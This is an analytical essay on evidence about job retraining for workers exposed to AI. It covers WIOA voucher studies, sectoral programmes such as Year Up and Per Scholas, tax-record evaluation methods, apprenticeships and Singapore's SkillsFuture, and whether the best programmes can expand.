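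Trainees from occupations with little exposure to AI had large earnings gains throughout the period. For those from highly exposed occupations, the gain rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24. Hyman and colleagues attribute this rise mainly to moves into less exposed work and partly to more courses in skills that complement AI.

The first version, published in August 2025, had a different emphasis. It covered about 1.6 million spells up to 2023 and gave a single average gain for exposed workers of $1,470 a quarter. Hyman and colleagues stressed that people who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained only about $1,040, 29% less than exposed workers who trained for other jobs. They credited the strong results of recent years to a tight labour market, in which firms had to consider applicants they would normally pass over.

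The later version adds a year of data, opens with the rise in returns, and gives moves away from exposed work as the main explanation. Both versions found that exposed workers generally did better by training for less exposed jobs, but that people in many occupations could earn more by moving into more exposed work.

The size of the recent gains is hard to believe. A gain of $3,000 a quarter, from vouchers worth around $2,500, is $12,000 a year. That is about 12 times the average in the randomised trials. The trial average is lower partly because it includes people who were offered a place but never started. But even if only half of those offered a place trained, the average gain per trainee would be about $2,000 a year. Caseworkers may also steer the most promising people into training, and matching on recorded characteristics would not remove that advantage.

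The study's first version also had usable occupation codes for only 22% of training spells, and followed earnings for only three calendar quarters after people left the programme. The exposed trainees differed from the workers typically discussed in connection with AI. The most common were customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, according to Harvard Gazette (2025). Software developers and lawyers have more income to replace, and Roodman and Massenkoff caution that skilled professionals may need years of retraining to recover theirs.

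### Retraining when jobs are scarce

If the gains of 2022–24 came from a tight labour market, they could shrink just when AI has displaced many people and vacancies are few. But when Card, Kluve and Weber extended their review to more than 200 evaluations in 2018, they found suggestive evidence that programmes work better in weak labour markets. Employers can be choosier when jobs are scarce, so a qualification may count for more. The WIOA results don't overturn that finding, because they come from one country during an unusual recovery from the pandemic, but neither result is reliable enough to base plans on.

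Training may also change who gets a job without adding any. Suppose 100 trainees and 100 other people apply for 100 vacancies, and each group would have filled 50 of them without the training. If the course raises the number of trainees hired to 60, only 40 of the others get jobs. An evaluation comparing the two groups would show a gain of 20 percentage points, although the total number of people hired is still 100. This effect matters little for a trial with a few hundred participants in a large city, but it could matter a great deal for a programme that retrained hundreds of thousands of displaced office workers.

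## Which training programmes raise earnings, and whether they can expand

The average programme in the randomised trials that Anthropic reviewed raised earnings by about $1,000 a year, but Work Shift reports that a few programmes raised them by $5,000 to $10,000. Those few used sectoral training, which prepares people for specific jobs in one industry and lets employers help decide what they learn. The best known, Year Up United, began in Boston in 2000 and takes people aged 18 to 24 who have finished high school but have no clear route to a career.

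### How sectoral training works

Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, describe the steps that the main programmes share:

1. Staff test applicants' reading and maths, and look for signs of motivation such as turning up to the required interviews.
2. Participants train for a particular job, usually towards a certificate that the whole industry recognises. They also practise workplace skills.
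3. Staff place them in internships or jobs with employers they already know.
4. Staff stay in touch with the worker and the employer afterwards, so that a problem at work or at home is less likely to cost the worker the job.

Year Up requires the most from employers. Participants take full-time classes for about five months, then intern for six months, often at large companies. Abt Global's *Building Back Better Opportunities for Young Adults and Businesses* (2021) puts the cost at $28,290 per participant, part of which employers pay.

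The screening turns most applicants away. WorkAdvance was a trial of four sectoral programmes in New York City, Tulsa and north-east Ohio. Tessler, Bangser and colleagues (2014) report in *Meeting the Needs of Workers and Employers* that on average only one in five applicants was eligible and qualified. Applicants needed reading and maths at a sixth- to tenth-grade level, depending on the programme, and some had to pass a drug test. One of the four programmes, Per Scholas, trains people in the Bronx for IT jobs. It also rejects applicants who could easily find work without its help, according to Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025).

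Everyone in the control group had also passed the screening, so it doesn't inflate the trial results. But the results apply only to the kind of people who pass, as Arnold Ventures warns about Year Up. Suppose a programme has 1,000 applicants and raises earnings by $5,000 a year for the 200 who qualify. If it admitted all 1,000 and the other 800 gained nothing, the average gain would drop to $1,000 a year, no better than ordinary training.

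### The tax-record study

Fewer than 1% of the roughly 5,000 job training programmes in the United States have been through a randomised trial. In *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) looked for a cheaper way to evaluate the rest. They linked the records of 105,216 participants to tax data on all American adults from 1999 to 2025. A machine-learning model then predicted what each participant would have earned without the programme, based on the earnings of non-participants with similar work histories, ages, families and neighbourhoods. The estimated gain is the participant's actual earnings minus this prediction.

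LaLonde's work in the 1980s had given economists good reason to distrust comparisons of this kind. Chetty and colleagues therefore checked their estimates against 37 randomised trials, in which the effect on annual earnings ranged from a loss of $1,188 to a gain of $27,303. The true range is probably narrower, because the most extreme estimates partly reflect chance. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.93. The new method was typically off by about $2,070, close to the $2,130 error that chance alone produces in a typical trial.

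A statistical test confirmed that the method is biased. Most of the bias seems to come from job subsidies and welfare-to-work schemes, because the estimated bias was zero without them. The margin of error is about $4,060 either way, so an estimate can distinguish Year Up from a programme that has no effect, but it could easily miss a gain of $1,000, which is what the average programme produces.

Chetty leads Opportunity Capital, which builds on these methods to invest in training programmes, so he has an interest in their success. Other organisations ran the 37 trials, so the benchmark is harder to question than if his own team had run them.

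For Year Up, the study gives these annual gains in 2025 dollars:

| Participants | Method | Gain in annual earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Trial of 2013–14, nine sites | Randomised trial | $9,627 |
| The same people | Tax records | $10,116 |
| Enrolled in 2007 | Tax records | $5,198 |
| Enrolled in 2017 | Tax records | $12,000 |
| Enrolled in 2022 | Tax records | $9,077 |
| One city ("City A"), 2007 and 2022 | Tax records | $3,781 and $13,247 |
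| Another city ("City B"), average for 2007 to 2022 | Tax records | $6,783, with no upward trend |

In the first two rows, earnings are averaged over the second to fifth years after enrolment, while the other rows use only the second year. The rise between 2007 and 2017 is statistically significant, but the fall after 2017 is not. Chetty and colleagues suggest that the programme improved with practice.

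Year Up may also have become better at choosing applicants. If staff in 2017 picked more motivated people than staff in 2007, and the difference did not show up in the tax records, the estimated gain would rise even if the training stayed the same. The researchers allow for errors of the size they found in the trials, but a change in selection over ten years could produce a larger error. Even so, a single trial result is a poor guide to what Year Up achieves in another city or year.

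### Why placement matters, and how long the gains last

Chetty and colleagues compared 271 combinations of Year Up site and enrolment year. The best predictor of earnings gains was the share of participants who got a full-time job in the field they had trained for within four months of finishing. The average gain was $3,040 a year where that share was under 31%, and $10,163 where it was 80% or more. The curriculum is much the same everywhere, so the researchers attribute the larger gains to the placements.

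That is plausible but hard to prove. A city with plenty of vacancies would have both high placement rates and large gains, whatever Year Up's staff did. The researchers also calculate that bias in their method could account for up to 88% of the relationship.

The WorkAdvance trial, which assigned people at random, supports the same explanation, though Katz worked on both studies. In the second and third years, WorkAdvance raised average earnings by 13% but the number of quarters worked by only 5%, so most of the gain must have come from better-paid jobs. The share of people working in the industry they had trained for rose from 21% to 45%.

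The industry a programme trained people for also mattered. Per Scholas raised earnings by 31%. St. Nicks Alliance, which trained people in Brooklyn for pest control and environmental clean-up, got more of them into those industries but left earnings unchanged. Average pay in those industries was about the same as in the jobs people found elsewhere.

Placement without training seems to achieve less. Two WorkAdvance providers initially sent about half of their participants straight into jobs, but largely stopped because they thought the results were poor. People who joined later did somewhat better, but the difference could be due to chance.

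Katz and colleagues think many employers hold back from providing this training, even though it is valuable, because a rival can hire the worker once it is finished. Suppose a $6,000 course makes someone $3,000 a year more productive at any firm in the industry for five years. The course produces $15,000 in extra output, but a firm that expects the worker to leave after a year would get back at most $3,000.

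Transferable skills would also explain why Year Up's gains outlast the first job. Within five years of enrolling, 90% of participants had changed employers. These participants still earned $5,762 a year more than Chetty and colleagues predicted they would have earned without the programme.

In the longest trial of Per Scholas, the earnings gain shrank after the eighth year. People offered a place earned over $5,000 a year more than the control group in the seventh and eighth years, but $2,486 more in the ninth and $1,971 more in the tenth, and neither of the later figures was distinguishable from zero. Arnold Ventures, which paid for the long-term follow-up, notes that the drop could be due to chance. The control group also seems to have caught up, since its earnings rose by 20% between the eighth and tenth years, compared with 9% for people offered a place. Those years fell around the pandemic,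 when American pay rose fastest for low-paid workers, so the skills may not have lost their value. The estimated total gain over ten years was still about $42,000, for a programme that costs about $8,000.

### Training for people who still have jobs

Most participants in these trials were out of work when they enrolled. Someone whose job is changing because of AI might do better to learn while still employed, and many firms say they are helping workers do so. In a 2024 survey by Abel and co-authors, firms that had adopted AI were retraining their workers faster than they were changing their headcounts.

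The best-known example is Ingka Group, which runs most IKEA stores. It said in 2023 that it had trained 8,500 call-centre workers as interior design advisers since 2021, while a chatbot took over nearly half of customers' enquiries. Retraining staff whom software might otherwise have displaced is promising, but Ingka did not report how their pay or length of service compared with those of similar workers.

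As of December 2026, there also appears to be no published randomised trial that measures whether a course in AI skills raises later pay or protects jobs. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it aimed to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030.

The closest evidence on AI training is indirect. In Denmark, earnings did not change at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots. Some of those workplaces also trained their staff, but the study did not test the training. Courses that complement AI explain only the smaller part of the recent gains that Hyman and colleagues found among WIOA trainees. Learning to use a chatbot may well make someone faster at a task, but if everyone in the occupation learns it, employers have little reason to pay more for the skill.

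Apprenticeships combine a paid job with teaching, so an employer commits to the trainee before the training starts. Jacobs and Canedy found that apprenticeships were associated with the best results of any WIOA training, but they made up only 2% of that training in 2023–24. The comparison somewhat overstates their benefit, because apprentices have already persuaded an employer to hire them.

France has shown that apprenticeships can expand quickly. Participation there more than doubled to 1 million in five years, according to Work Shift's description of a paper by Rachel Lipson, an adviser to RAISE US. The government paid a large subsidy for each apprentice, and most of the growth was in higher education. These figures count only enrolments. Lipson also warns that governments may pay for training that would have happened anyway. For example, if French firms would have taken on 450,000 of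 the 1 million apprentices without the subsidy, each additional apprentice cost the government about 1.8 times the subsidy.

Singapore pays for training throughout people's careers. In 2016, its SkillsFuture scheme began giving citizens aged 25 and over S$500 to spend on approved courses, and in 2024 it added S$4,000 for those aged 40 and over. About 555,000 people took government-supported courses in 2024, in a country of 6 million. Enrolment figures need some care, since a criminal syndicate obtained nearly S$40 million through false training claims in 2017.

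There is much less evidence that SkillsFuture raises pay than that people use it. Those who sign up may be people who would have been promoted anyway. The minimum age for the larger credit offers a good test, because researchers could compare people who had just turned 40 with people slightly too young to qualify, as the study of American wage insurance did at age 50.

### Whether sectoral programmes can grow

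The best programmes train very few people compared with the number who lose jobs. Chetty and colleagues' records from Year Up, Per Scholas and Project QUEST (a programme in San Antonio) cover 84,124 participants outside the trials between 2007 and 2023. That is about 5,000 a year across the three programmes, while American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in a typical month.

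Putting a million people through Year Up, at $28,290 each, would cost about $28 billion, more than 50 times what the government spends each year on WIOA training vouchers. Employers would also have to provide a million six-month internships. They have been hiring fewer beginners for office work, so the programme could run short of placements when the most people need them.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Expanding Economic Opportunities Through Evidence-Based Sector Training* (2023) presents an optimistic view of expansion, but argues that reaching thousands more workers will require changes such as shorter routes into jobs. A shorter programme might be good value, but it would not be the programme that the trials tested.

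Attempts to copy the best programmes have had mixed results. Katz and colleagues describe one in Illinois that trained people for well-paid manufacturing jobs and raised second-year earnings by 28%. Three later health care programmes had no detectable effect on earnings within three years. Their participants got little more training than the control groups, who found training elsewhere. The jobs they trained for also seem to have paid less than those targeted by Project QUEST, whose participants often became nurses.

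A provider's experience helps too. Hendra, Greenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Encouraging Evidence on a Sector-Focused Advancement Strategy*, found that WorkAdvance's results were strongest at Per Scholas, the most experienced provider, and less consistent at the newer ones. The review published by Anthropic recommends rapidly expanding one leading programme for a specific group of workers and rigorously measuring the results. That seems sensible, because a new provider can copy a curriculum in weeks but needs years to win employers' trust.

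A large expansion could also help trainees get jobs that would otherwise have gone to other jobseekers. Katz and colleagues cite a French experiment in which help with job searches made other jobseekers less likely to find work where unemployment was high, but not where the labour market was tight. They expect sectoral programmes to have less of this effect because such programmes train people for jobs that employers struggle to fill. If AI reduced hiring across many industries at once, there would be fewer of those jobs.

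People displaced in mid-career are harder to help. Year Up takes nobody over 24, and the average ages in the two Per Scholas trials were 31 and 33. The WorkAdvance control group earned under $15,000 a year, so a job in computer support, which paid about $49,000 on average at the time, was a large raise. An accountant who had been earning $80,000 would have to take a large pay cut to do the same job. Jacobs and Canedy found that results under WIOA worsened with age, and they suspect the true decline is steeper because their data leave out people who never found work.

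The jobs these programmes train people for may not last. Per Scholas trains help-desk technicians, and Year Up concentrates on information technology, business and finance. Software can already answer many help-desk questions, and young people's employment has fallen in customer support and software development. Good programmes can change what they teach, as Per Scholas did when it moved from teaching computer repair in the early 2000s to a wider range of IT skills in the 2010s. But it had years to make that change, and IT employers were still hiring.

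Year Up's earnings gains have held up so far. People who enrolled in 2022 earned about $9,100 more in 2024 than they would have without the programme, according to a prediction based on tax records, even though hiring of young people for work exposed to AI had been falling since late 2022. This is encouraging, but the prediction comes from people facing the same job market, so the gain could stay the same while both groups earned less. Anyone who enrolled in 2026 will also be competing with much better software than the class of 2022 did.
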